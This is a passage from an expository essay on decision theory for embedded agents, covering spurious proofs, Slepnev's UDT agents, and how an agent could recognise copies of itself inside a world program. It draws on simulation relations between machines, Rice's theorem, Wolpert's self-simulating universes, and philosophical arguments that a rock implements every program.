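4. So if the pair has a proof, the pair is true. The agent's formal system, the fixed set of axioms and rules in which it reasons, can carry out steps 1 to 3 and prove this conditional.
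5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that proves "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" also proves the statement itself. So the pair has a proof.

If the agent reaches this proof first, it takes $5. It has made no logical error, and it believes nothing false, because its choice of $5 makes the second half of the pair true. Researchers call such a proof spurious because it is valid but gives no sensible answer about what would have happened if the agent had taken $10.

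The outcome depends on the order of the search, since an agent that first proved that taking $10 yields $10 would take the $10. Slepnev's 2010 agent is safer because it collects every theorem within its length limit before choosing. In the five-and-ten problem, it also proves that taking $10 implies getting $10, the largest payoff it finds. But the limit has to be large enough for the genuine proofs, and in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls it a magic constant that can't be derived from the world program alone. Without a limit, the agent would have to stop at some point, and it might find a spurious proof before the genuine one.

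### Agents that avoid spurious proofs

Slepnev's 2011 agent removes the limit with the help of an imaginary device, a halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of some statement stops only if there is one, so the oracle can also tell the agent whether a statement has a proof of any length. The agent does three things:

1. If its formal system proves that it will not take some act, it immediately takes that act.
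2. Otherwise, for each act *a*, it looks for a payoff *w* such that the system proves that A() = *a* implies W() = *w*.
3. It takes the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev describes step 1 as playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, the system proves from the text of the world program that taking $10 implies getting $10. If it also proved that taking $10 implies getting $0, the two theorems together would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, it has no spurious proof about the $10. The same reasoning shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev notes that it also applies to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

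An outsider who trusts the agent's proof system can prove which act the agent will take. The agent cannot follow this reasoning within that system, because the reasoning assumes that the system is sound, and the system cannot prove its own soundness.

Step 1 also deals with the machine that always prints "cooperate". To prove that the machine's output equals the agent's, the agent's system would have to prove that the agent cooperates, and therefore that it doesn't defect. Step 1 would then make the agent defect, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore doesn't prove the equation, however often the two outputs have matched in the past. It does prove that defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3, so the agent defects. The agent accepts an equality of outputs only if it can prove it without first knowing what it will do, so a record of past matches doesn't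 mislead it.

Researchers later restated these agents in provability logic, a branch of logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". This version, called modal UDT, needs neither the oracle nor the rule about playing chicken. The agent considers the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks each act in turn to see whether the system proves that the act implies that payoff, and it takes the first act for which it does.

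When the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it first looks for a proof that one of its actions implies a payoff of 5. If the system proved that defecting implies 5, the agent and its copy would both defect and get 1. If it proved that cooperating implies 5, both would cooperate and get 3. Either way the system would have proved a falsehood, so a sound system proves neither, and the agent moves on to 3. A sound system can't prove that defecting implies 3 either, because both would then defect and get 1. But the system does prove that cooperating implies 3, because the copy's output equals the agent's and mutual cooperation gives 3, so the agent cooperates.

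Modal UDT also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. It starts with the payoff of $10 and finds the non-spurious proof that taking $10 yields it, so it never considers what taking $5 or getting $0 would involve. It always takes the action named in the premise of the theorem it acts on, so the premise is true, and if the proof system is sound, the payoff follows.

These successes depend on the world being easy to reason about. Participants in the discussion under Slepnev's 2011 post said they had a good account of problems in which simple proofs link each act to a payoff, but none for a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players' payoffs differ even slightly. An agent can go wrong even on Newcomb's problem if it can predict its predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a predictor whose formal system the agent's own system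 cannot prove consistent. The agent's system proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. The post grants that an agent with such doubts about its predictor might be right to take both boxes, but still treats the one-sidedness of the proofs as worrying.

### Dependencies the agent cannot find

A copy may also be too well hidden in a world program for the agent to prove anything about it. Suppose somebody takes the agent's code, renames every symbol, scrambles the result and runs it in an interpreter on an emulated computer. They then put the emulator inside a world program that also simulates a planet and several billion people. The world still depends on what the agent outputs, and there may even be a proof of how it depends. But the agent would have to discover that some of the operations deep in the program always give the same output as A, and no general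 procedure can decide such questions.

An agent that uses proof search still has to find its copies. In the discussion of the 2011 model, one participant pointed out that nobody tells the agent where they are. If the system can prove a scrambled world program equivalent to a tidy one, the agent can unscramble it and do well. Another participant considered making the agent's choices look open to its own formal system by replacing the agent's program throughout the world with an equivalent one that the system couldn't analyse. The participant then realised that anyone who could find every instance of the agent to replace it would already have solved the problem.

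UDT does remove the need to define a copy before looking for one. It also changes which mistakes the agent makes. A sound system never proves that a stranger's output equals the agent's when it doesn't, so no such proof will lead the agent to cooperate with a false twin. The agent can still overlook a real twin, which is by far the more expensive mistake in Newcomb's problem. An agent that overlooks its copy may fail to prove any theorem that links an act to a definite payoff, and it doesn't then automatically follow CDT. Slepnev's 2011 agent gives up in that case, so a practical agent would need a fallback.

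Dai's probabilities would let an agent estimate how likely two programs are to agree without a proof, but they bring back spurious reasoning in a form that is harder to rule out. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world in which act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. Suppose the agent's intuition subroutine assigns 99% probability to the statements that act 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that act 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent then takes act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent did not take act 1. Checking the subroutine's statements for truth would therefore never expose the fault. A good subroutine must meet some requirement beyond accuracy, but nobody in the discussion could say what it is.

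One suggested remedy is to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. Every act then has some probability, so the agent can estimate what usually happens when it takes that act. This works only if the agent's copies deviate at the same moments as the agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent nearly always takes one box, and the copy inside the predictor has a separate source of randomness. When the agent occasionally takes both boxes by accident, the copy has almost certainly taken one, so the opaque box is full. Taking both would then seem worth about $1,001,000, compared with about $1,000,000 for taking one. To prevent this, somebody would have to connect the agent and its copies to the same source of randomness, which requires knowing where the copies are. A participant in the 2011 discussion thought such a connection was unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

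### Copies as other agents

In *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem*, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez (2026) starts from the same failure and suggests that agents reuse a skill they need anyway. Vazquez Nuñez wrote the post that February during MATS 9.0, an AI safety research programme. "Simulation" in the title means imagining hypothetical events, including ones that the agent knows its own choices will prevent. People do this easily. A cook who is nearly certain not to touch a hot stove can still imagine in detail what touching it would be like, and so wears gloves and turns the stove off afterwards. An idealised agent that follows strict logic can't do the same with an event it has ruled out.

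Vazquez Nuñez proposes that an agent should model itself, or copies of itself, as though they were external agents. An agent that can reason about what a stranger would do can then use the same methods to reason about its own hypothetical behaviour. People seem to treat their future selves this way. Someone who sets an alarm clock estimates how sleepy their future self will be, much as they might for another person. If this is right, a single theory might cover both cooperation between different agents and an agent's cooperation with itself over time.

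The idea would help with the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that doesn't treat its own choice as a fact about itself has less opportunity to prove strange things from that fact. But Vazquez Nuñez admits that it only postpones the difficulty, since nobody has explained how an agent that is part of the world could represent something as external to itself. The proposal also doesn't cover copies. If an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma models its twin as just another player with its own choice to make, it has no reason to expect the twin's act to change with its own, so it will defect. To cooperate, it would also have to know that the twin's output always equals its own, which it can't learn just from modelling the twin as external.

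## When does one program contain a simulation of another?

An agent that can't deduce what depends on its algorithm needs a test it can apply to its world model. The test is easiest to state if the agent and the model are the same kind of object. The agent's decision algorithm is a program, and the agent uses its world model to compute predictions, so the model can be a program too. Let Turing machines A and M represent the agent and the model, respectively. Whether M contains A is then a mathematical question about two transition rules. The agent already has a description of A in the right form, whereas to look for diamonds in M, it would first have to work out how M represents them.

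### Matching one system's steps with another's

Theoretical computer science has a standard relation, called simulation, for comparing systems that move from state to state by labelled steps. A relation R between the states of two systems is a simulation if it meets this condition:

For every pair (p, q) in R, if the first system has a step labelled α from p to p′, then the second system has a step labelled α from q to some state q′ such that (p′, q′) is also in R.

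The new pair is also in R, so the condition applies to it too, and the match continues for as long as the first system runs.

Suppose an obedient robot watches a lamp and presses the button of the same colour. An erratic robot also watches the lamp but may press either button. The erratic robot simulates the obedient one, because it has a matching step for everything the obedient robot does. The reverse isn't true, because the erratic robot can see green and press red, which the obedient robot never does.

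In a bisimulation, for every pair (p, q), q must match each step of p and p must match each step of q. This is stricter than having one simulation in each direction. For example, suppose one robot always presses a button after seeing the lamp, and another sometimes freezes instead. The second simulates the first, since it can choose not to freeze. The first also simulates the second, because a frozen robot takes no steps, leaving nothing to match. But no bisimulation pairs their starting states, because a frozen robot can't match the press of a button. Usage varies between fields, and nLab's *simulation*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, defines a simulation as a function that must both preserve and reflect steps, which is closer to bisimulation.

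The one-way relation looks more suitable for finding an agent inside a world, because the world does many things that the agent doesn't. However, the erratic robot simulates both the obedient robot and a contrary robot that always presses the wrong colour. So when a system has several possible next steps, simulating the obedient robot is poor evidence that it follows that robot's rule.

### What an embedded agent needs from a definition

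A definition for embedded agents has to allow for the ways in which a world can interfere with an agent inside it. Three requirements follow from this:

- The agent can stop existing. If it drops an anvil on its own head, M should be able to represent a world that continues without it.
- The agent runs alongside the rest of the world, which doesn't pause while the agent thinks.
- The world can interrupt the agent in the middle of a computation.

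Three more requirements concern the search. The agent should be able to decide efficiently whether M contains A and, if so, find where. The answer should also depend on what A computes, so that the agent can still find a copy written in a different style.

### The simulation embedding

A very simple agent, A, has a tape whose first cell holds an observation, 0 or 1. A writes its act in the second cell by copying the observation there, then returns to the first cell and halts.

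| Current state | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | right | Saw 0 |
| Start | 1 | 1 | right | Saw 1 |
| Saw 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | left | Halt |
| Saw 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | left | Halt |

To apply the simulation relation, we label each step with the symbol scanned, the symbol written and the move. A simulation embedding of A in M is a simulation between A's states and M's states that pairs A's starting state with some state of M, which needn't be M's starting state.

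Suppose M takes some steps of its own, then follows the four lines above with the states renamed, and then takes further steps. Pairing each of A's states with its renamed counterpart gives a simulation embedding. In effect, the world program calls A as a subroutine. A takes no steps after halting, so M can do anything from then on, including never calling A again. The definition therefore allows the agent to stop existing, as required.

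M has no such freedom while A is running, because both machines are deterministic and have exactly one step for each state and scanned symbol. If M has a step that matches A's, it has no other step for that state and symbol, so the one-way relation holds in both directions until A halts. This removes the erratic robot's ambiguity, but it also means that nothing else in the world can change while the agent is thinking, and nothing can interrupt the agent.

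The search is easy. It starts by listing every pair of a state of A and a state of M. It then goes through the list and deletes each pair (p, q) for which some step from p has no matching step from q that leads to a pair still on the list. It repeats this until a pass deletes nothing. Every pass except the last deletes at least one pair, so for the four-state agent and a model with a thousand states, which form 4,000 pairs, there are at most 4,001 passes. If a pair that includes A's starting state remains, M contains A.

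This procedure examines M's transition rule, not its run, so it could find the four lines in a part of M's program that M never reaches. No general procedure can predict whether M will reach them.

### The weak simulation embedding

To let the world act between the agent's steps, one can weaken the condition. A weak simulation embedding again pairs A's starting state with some state of M, but now the second condition reads:

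For every pair (p, q) in R, if A has a step labelled α from p to p′, then M has a step labelled α from q to some q′, and a path of zero or more steps leads from q′ to some q″ such that (p′, q″) is in R.

Suppose that after A's first step, M moves the head one more cell to the right before taking A's second step. The act then ends up in the third cell instead of the second. No simulation embedding exists, since A has no such extra move, but a weak one does. Weak embeddings therefore allow a world to give an agent its own memory in scattered cells and to do other computation between the agent's steps. Now suppose that M makes the extra move only if the second cell holds 0, and otherwise halts. The weak embedding still holds because a path to the agent's next state still exists, although M will sometimes halt before A's second step.

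The search is still efficient. The agent first works out which states of M have a path between them, then deletes pairs as before.

Unfortunately, the existence of a path is far too little to ask. Consider this machine:

| Current state | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 or 1 | same symbol | right | Look |
| Look | 0 | 0 | none | Put 0 |
| Look | 1 | 1 | none | Put 1 |
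| Put 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | left | End |
| Put 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | left | End |

We can pair Start with Begin, Saw 0 with Put 0, Saw 1 with Put 1, and Halt with End. If A scans 0 in Start, it writes 0, moves right and enters Saw 0. From Begin, the other machine also writes 0 and moves right, but it enters Look, and a path leads from Look to Put 0. If A scans 1 instead, a path leads from Look to Put 1. The remaining steps match directly, so this pairing is a weak simulation embedding of A.

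Yet the machine never changes its tape. It discards the first cell's value, reads the second, and writes back what was already there. If the tape starts with 1 and 0, A leaves two 1s, while this machine leaves 1 and 0. The path from Look to Put 1 exists, but the machine doesn't take it on this tape. Under the definition, that counts as an interruption of the agent, even though the machine is following a different rule.

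The problem gets much worse in larger machines. For each of the two symbols a machine might scan, its state specifies one of two symbols to write and one of three moves, counting "none" as a move. That makes six options per symbol and 36 kinds of state. Consider a machine with one state of each kind, arranged in a ring so that every step leads to the next state. From any point in the ring, a path leads to a state of any kind, so every step of every Turing machine with these symbols and moves has a match. By the weak definition, this ring of 36 states contains every such machine, even though the symbols it scans never affect which state comes next.

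One remedy is to compare whole snapshots, including the tape, instead of states alone. The agent would need a rule for reading some of M's snapshots as snapshots of A. Whenever M went from one of these to another within the same call of A, the second would have to be the snapshot that A's rule produces from the first. The machine that never changes its tape fails this test if the agent reads M's tape as A's tape, because after scanning 1 its snapshot should have the state Saw 1.

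But under the stricter test, the agent can no longer search efficiently. Between two of A's steps, M could run an arbitrary program and let A continue only if that program stops, so no general procedure can tell whether A ever takes its next step. The agent also needs some limit on how it may interpret M's snapshots, because with a sufficiently contrived interpretation it could find A almost anywhere. Triviality arguments about physical computation depend on this freedom of interpretation.

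### Machines that compute the same function

All the tests so far detect only a particular implementation of A. They don't depend on the names of its states, but they do depend on the order of its steps. Another machine could copy the observation by first writing 0 in the second cell, then checking the first cell and returning to the second to write a 1 only if the first contains a 1. This machine produces the same tape as A in every case, but it contains no simulation embedding of A.

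An embedding up to equivalence allows for this. It consists of a machine A′ that computes the same function as A, together with a weak simulation embedding of A′ in M. The three definitions compare as follows:

| | Simulation embedding | Weak embedding | Weak embedding up to equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stop existing | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent runs alongside the world | no | yes | yes |
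| World can interrupt the agent | no | yes | yes |
| Efficient search | yes | yes | no |
| Ignores how the agent is written | no | no | yes |
| Excludes machines that follow another rule | yes | no | no |

The definition that ignores how the agent is written does not allow an efficient search, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. This is true even for programs that always give an output, and even if the part of the world program that might be a copy has already been identified. Any such procedure could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this in general.

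1. Take any program T, and suppose someone wants to know whether it ever stops.
2. Build a subroutine B that, given an observation *n* symbols long, runs T for *n* steps. If T hasn't stopped by then, B outputs whatever the agent would output on that observation. If T has stopped, B outputs a different act.
3. If T never stops, B agrees with the agent on every observation.
4. If T stops after *k* steps, B disagrees with the agent on every observation of *k* or more symbols.
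5. A procedure that could tell whether B and the agent compute the same function would therefore also tell whether T ever stops.

The agent could compare itself with B on a million short observations, find perfect agreement, and still not know whether B is a copy. Rice's theorem generalises the result to any property that depends only on the function a program computes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide which programs have it.

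The proof depends on observations having no maximum length. If only finitely many observations are possible, and both programs always give an output, an agent can decide whether the programs are equivalent by comparing their outputs for every observation. This is seldom practical, since a 1,000-bit observation can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. The theorem rules out a method that works for every candidate, but an agent may still be able to prove that two particular programs are equivalent.

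Even an agent facing a single decision needs to check for agreement on more than its present observation. Two unrelated programs with two possible acts can easily choose the same act on one observation by coincidence, just as the two pink calculators happen to share a colour.

### Simulating a universe, including the simulator

A definition can also ignore intermediate steps and consider only results. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, takes this approach because he thinks the step-matching relation doesn't capture what people mean when they wonder whether our universe is a simulation. He divides the state of a universe V into the state *w* of an environment and the state *n* of a computer. The function *g*(*t*, *w*₀, *n*₀) gives the universe's state at time *t* if it starts with *w*₀ and *n*₀.

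On this definition, V simulates another universe V′ if, for every starting state of V′ and every later time Δ*t*′, somebody could set up V so that its computer eventually stops with the state of V′ at Δ*t*′ in its memory. The computer may use a different program for each Δ*t*′, and it needn't pass through the history of V′ in order.

Wolpert's definition describes what V's computer could do if suitably prepared. It doesn't give a test to an agent searching for copies, which wants to know what a particular system is doing now. His examples also show why results alone aren't enough. When a universe simulates itself, its computer could sit idle until the moment it is supposed to predict, then observe its surroundings and copy down what it sees. Wolpert calls this cheating and suggests shielding the computer from its environment after an initial period. A shielded computer can still cheat more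 mildly by only counting the time until that moment and doing the real calculation afterwards. By comparison, step-matching rules out a recording, because a recording doesn't follow the rule that produced the events.

Wolpert proves that a universe can simulate itself, under three assumptions. The universe's evolution is computable, it contains a universal computer with as much memory as it needs, and the computer's environment has finitely many states. Then for any interval Δ*t*, the computer can start with a program that eventually outputs the state of the whole universe Δ*t* after the start, including the computer's own state. The same program works for every starting state of the environment. The proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text.

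A computer that simulates the universe containing it can work out its own state at time Δ*t* only after Δ*t* has passed. Suppose it had finished by Δ*t*. Its memory at that moment would have to contain a complete description of both the environment and that same memory. If the environment has more than one possible state, this description is longer than the memory's contents, a contradiction. So an agent that simulated its entire universe to find out what it will do would get the answer only after it had acted.

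A world model can also contain itself without storing an endless series of smaller models. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* describes how to do this with lazy evaluation. The model stores a rule for generating each part of the world and computes a part only when it is queried, as programmers do with infinite lists. But some questions about such a model have no computable answer, and others take longer to answer than the agent has to decide. An agent may therefore be unable to locate its copies in time, even if its model contains all of them.

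Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no general procedure can decide which universes can simulate a given universe, or which can simulate themselves. It is also not always possible to tell whether a universe that simulates itself will keep doing so accurately. The simulation might be perfect up to some future date and wrong afterwards, just as the subroutine B might agree with the agent until the observations get long enough. At that date, Wolpert says, the simulated people and the people simulating them would split into two versions with an identical past.

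### Encrypted copies

A system can also run an agent's algorithm in a form that no outsider could recognise. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it first. Anyone with the key can then decrypt the result and get the same output as if the computation had run on the original data. Since the data can include a program, a computer can run an entire program this way.

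Wolpert imagines beings who simulate a universe under this kind of encryption and then lose the key. The simulation remains perfectly accurate, but they can't read it without an enormous amount of computation, and its evolution is indistinguishable to them from random noise. The inhabitants' experiences would be the same as in an unencrypted simulation.

A region of the agent's world model that looks like noise may therefore be an encrypted copy of the agent. Decryption would match the region's states to the agent's steps, but the agent can't feasibly find that match without the key. So whether one system simulates another is a separate question from whether a searcher can recognise the simulation, even if the searcher knows the region's complete physical state.

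How much the agent loses by overlooking an encrypted copy depends on what happens to the copy's output. If a predictor runs the agent under encryption, decrypts the forecast and fills a box accordingly, the copy matters as much as any other. The agent might still discover the link between its choice and the box by reasoning about what the predictor is for. If everyone has lost the key, the copy's choice no longer affects the contents of any box, and the copy matters only if the agent cares about what happens inside the simulation.

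### A finite region of a world

The Turing machine M represents the whole world as one tape and one head, so an agent inside it has no obvious location. Lewandowski and colleagues define embedding so that the agent has one. They call a world a universal-local environment if, like the Game of Life, it can carry out any computation with a single local rule. A cell's boundary consists of the surrounding cells that affect its next state.

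Any finite region of such a world has a boundary, and the present state of the region and its boundary is enough to compute the region's next state. Computing further ahead requires a larger boundary. In the Game of Life, the boundary of a single cell grows from 8 cells for one step to 24 for two.

An embedded automaton consists of two functions and three finite sets of cells, which hold its input, output and internal state. Both functions take the input and the internal state. One gives the output, and the other gives the next internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary of the internal cells over some number of steps is exactly the set of input cells, the automaton relates to the rest of the world as an agent does to an environment it can only partly observe.

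This helps a searching agent decide which bits of matter in any detailed model to count as the input. Here the input is whatever can affect the internal cells from outside within the chosen number of steps, so the world's own rule determines what it is and no label is needed.

But the construction doesn't identify which regions run the agent's algorithm. Because the local rule is the same everywhere, an empty region of the same shape follows the same function as the agent's region. Only the contents differ, as when only one of two identical computers has a program loaded. The agent would have to examine each region's starting state and work out what it leads to, which brings back the questions of matching steps or functions. The three sets of cells are also fixed in place. A glider, a pattern in the Game of Life that travels diagonally across the grid, soon leaves any finite region, as would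 a walking robot. Lewandowski and colleagues use their definition to study agents that must keep learning because the world exceeds their capacity, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which algorithm a region runs.

### Models that leave out the details

All these definitions apply to a model that includes the copy's inner workings. In practice, world models leave out almost all of that detail. An agent's model of the next room may represent a robot as a single object with a position and a colour, and its model of a predictor may contain only the predictor's track record. Such a model has no computational steps for the agent to match with those of its own algorithm, even if the real predictor runs that algorithm line by line.

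A somewhat more detailed model can mislead the agent. Suppose the model merges two states of the obedient robot, "has seen green" and "has seen red", into one, "has seen the lamp". From the merged state, the modelled robot may press either button, so it behaves like the erratic robot. The merged robot simulates both the obedient robot and the contrary one. Merging states never removes a match and can add new ones, so with the one-way relation, a coarser model tends to contain more apparent copies. Bisimulation avoids these false matches, but it would reject the merged robot as a copy of the obedient one, even if the real robot in the next room is obedient.

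Wolpert allows his universes to be coarse-grained portions of real ones, as long as the coarse description still evolves deterministically. The description of the merged robot fails that condition, because knowing that it has seen the lamp isn't enough to predict which button it will press. Wolpert notes that a deterministic machine can represent chance if it has an extra tape of random bits. The tape would let the model assign probabilities to the two buttons, but it wouldn't restore the link between lamp and button that distinguishes the obedient robot from the contrary one.

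A detailed model may be just as hard to use if the agent can't interpret it. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, to model agents like Alexei, who stand outside their world. A restricted version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how one could make this version produce diamonds instead of rewards. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict what the agent will sense, and nothing in them is labelled "diamond", so there is no way to find the diamonds. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* makes a similar point about neural networks. Training produces a model that describes the world but is hard to interpret, although people could reverse-engineer it with enough effort.

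An agent that knows its own program has an advantage over someone looking for diamonds, but only where its model carries out the copy's computation. A predictive program may instead reach the right forecast by a shortcut. If it has learned that the robot in the next room always presses the button matching the lamp's colour, it can predict every press without representing any of the robot's internal steps. To find out whether the robot is a copy, the agent would need evidence about how the robot works, so that it can add this detail to the model. Comparing A with the existing model can't provide it.

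## Does almost everything count as running the algorithm?

Suppose the agent's world model describes the robot in the next room down to the atoms. To decide whether these atoms run program P, the agent must specify which physical states count as which states of P. Philosophers of mind ran into the same problem when they asked what it takes for a brain to run a program. Some concluded that, on the most obvious answer, a rock runs every program.

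### The simple mapping account

The obvious definition of running an algorithm is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if someone can label its physical states with the computation's states so that whenever the computation goes from state s₁ to state s₂, the system goes from a state labelled s₁ to one labelled s₂. Many physical states can share a label, as when every voltage above some threshold counts as a 1.

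The account puts no limit on the choice of labels. Recall the obedient robot, which presses the button that matches the lamp, and the contrary robot, which presses the other one. When the lamp is green, each robot's program goes through three states. A clock on the wall also goes through three states in two minutes:

| Clock | Label from the obedient robot | Label from the contrary robot |
|---|---|---|
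| 12:00 | waiting | waiting |
| 12:01 | has seen green | has seen green |
| 12:02 | presses green | presses red |

The clock moves from the state labelled "waiting" to the state labelled "has seen green", and so on, as the obedient robot's program requires. So on the simple mapping account, the clock has run that program, and it has also run the contrary robot's program in the same two minutes.

Putnam gave this triviality argument the form of a proof in 1988, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs and criticises. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between A and B, so over seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside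 keep altering it slightly. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. We can label every state in s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ "A" and every state in the other three sets "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, and no physical state has two labels. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind and any object that never repeats a state.

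The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. Earlier still, Ian Hinckfuss had pointed out that the countless microscopic events in a pail of water might by chance briefly match a human mind's program. All three arguments threaten the theory that a mind is a computation, because if a rock runs every program, it also runs the program of a mind.

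### What happens to the search

An agent that used the simple mapping account as its test would find copies of itself in the clock, the wall and the pail, but could do nothing sensible with them. Suppose the obedient robot considers pressing red and wants to change every copy's output to match. It would have to imagine the clock's hands in a different position at 12:02, then work out how this affects everyone who reads the clock. If the robot instead only adds an equation setting its own output equal to the clock's, it gets a contradiction, because the same position of the hands counts as pressing green under one set of labels and as pressing red under another.

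In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill uses this kind of worry to argue, among other objections, that the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) is indeterminate. *Cheating Death in Damascus* bases FDT on "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function", but MacAskill denies that there is any fact about what implements what.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and none where the ordinary one shows a minus sign. For 2 + 2 it displays −4. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, so it runs a different algorithm. But people in that country may write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ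 only in notation. He thinks only the choice of interpretation could settle the question, since all that exists is two physical processes.

He then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor simulates the player, whether it runs the player's algorithm depends on how its symbols are interpreted, and the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. So under FDT, the player should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another. MacAskill expects the same problem for a version of FDT that requires only similar algorithms, and for any other account of when one process's output depends on another's.

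He allows that defenders of FDT could answer with a convincing theory of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. But he says that almost all existing theories let a single process run very many algorithms at once. Suppose some part of the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. When the agent imagines its algorithm giving a different output, it also has to imagine a different economy, and that change probably matters far more to the total value of the outcome than the boxes do. If the imagined economy were a billion dollars poorer whenever the output was "take one box", an agent that cared about the economy would give up the million in the opaque box to prevent a loss that its choice doesn't affect.

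MacAskill's two cases need different remedies. In the economy case, as with the clock and the wall, the problem is too many matches. The calculators raise a problem even if there are only two interpretations and both are sensible.

### Requiring the right response to other inputs

Chalmers rejects Putnam's proof because the rock only happened to go through the right states. To run a program, a system must be such that if it were in a state labelled A, it would go to a state labelled B, however it got there. Slightly different weather could have sent Putnam's rock into a state with no label. The encyclopedia gives the example of a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun, with its successive temperatures labelled 0, 1, 0, 1. In the evening, the same rock at the same temperature would cool instead.

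Putnam's labels also leave out any states of the program that never came up during the run. The table has no row for a red lamp, for example. The clock reproduces only what Chalmers calls a trace, the sequence of states in one run.

Chalmers shows that, for automata that take no input, a system needs only a reliable clock and a dial to meet this requirement. A dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to. We can write the system's state as [*i*, *j*], where *i* is the clock's reading and *j* is the dial's position.

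1. With the dial at 1, label [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on with the successive states of the automaton's actual run.
2. If some state of the automaton hasn't come up, give that label to [1, 2], and label [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on with the states that would follow it.
3. Continue with further dial positions until every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart.

Each labelled state would now reliably lead to the right next state, whether or not the labelled state actually occurs. Most objects contain something that can serve as a dial, such as a mark on a rock. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe anything interesting.

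Decision algorithms take inputs, which makes it harder for an arbitrary system to count as running one. A clock, for example, does the same thing whether the lamp is green or red. Putnam conceded this and made a weaker claim, that any system with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers finds that this is nearly true. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a recorder that keeps every input, we can label each possible record with the state the second machine would have reached after those inputs. The first machine then counts as running the primality test.

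This result is a problem for a theory of mind, which presumably should distinguish between thinking and doing nothing. It isn't a problem for FDT, because both machines compute the same function. An agent that mistook a lazy machine of this kind for a copy would still predict the machine's output correctly on every input.

To exclude the lazy machine, Chalmers divides each state into components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program's rule requires, for every combination of their states. A system that imitates the program by keeping records now has to record the entire previous state in every region. With three components, it triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original size. Such a system could not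 exist in practice, though Chalmers admits that his definition would still count it as running the program if it did. He also worries that the definition is too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value around in memory, so no fixed region corresponds to it.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program's run. A searching agent needs Chalmers's counterfactual requirement, even if critics find it arbitrary in the philosophy of mind, because a trace covers only one of the outputs the agent is considering.

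### Requiring causes

Other philosophers require each physical state to cause the next. This excludes the warming rock, because its temperature rises due to the sun rather than its earlier temperature. It also excludes a sequence of unrelated events that happen to occur in the right order.

In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and argues that a causal requirement excludes genuine computations. Someone who works through a Turing machine's program with pencil and paper draws one picture of the tape after another, and none of these pictures causes the next. Schweizer also imagines a person who tosses a coin before every step and follows the program's rule only if it lands heads. If every toss lands heads, he says, the person has carried out the computation, although no regularity of nature ensured it.

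Chalmers would count the marks on paper, because they depend on one another in the right way, with the person as part of the mechanism. A searching agent has good reason to agree, since a predictor might work out a player's choice by hand. But the agent could treat the coin-tosser as an extremely unreliable copy, because over ten steps the tosses all land heads only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

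A definition of computation that requires causal structure still counts everything as performing some computation, because everything has some causal structure. The encyclopedia calls this view limited pancomputationalism. Chalmers accepts it and denies only that a rock performs every computation. He thinks that whether a rock performs a particular complex computation is an objective matter.

### Limiting the mapping

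The clock in the table contributes only the passage of time. Whoever wrote its labels already had to know the program's run. Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that mappings like this are illegitimate because people construct them after the fact. In a short forum post, Petroncini contrasts the rock, whose labels depend on the program, with a computer's processor, where the same regions and voltages count as bits whatever program it runs.

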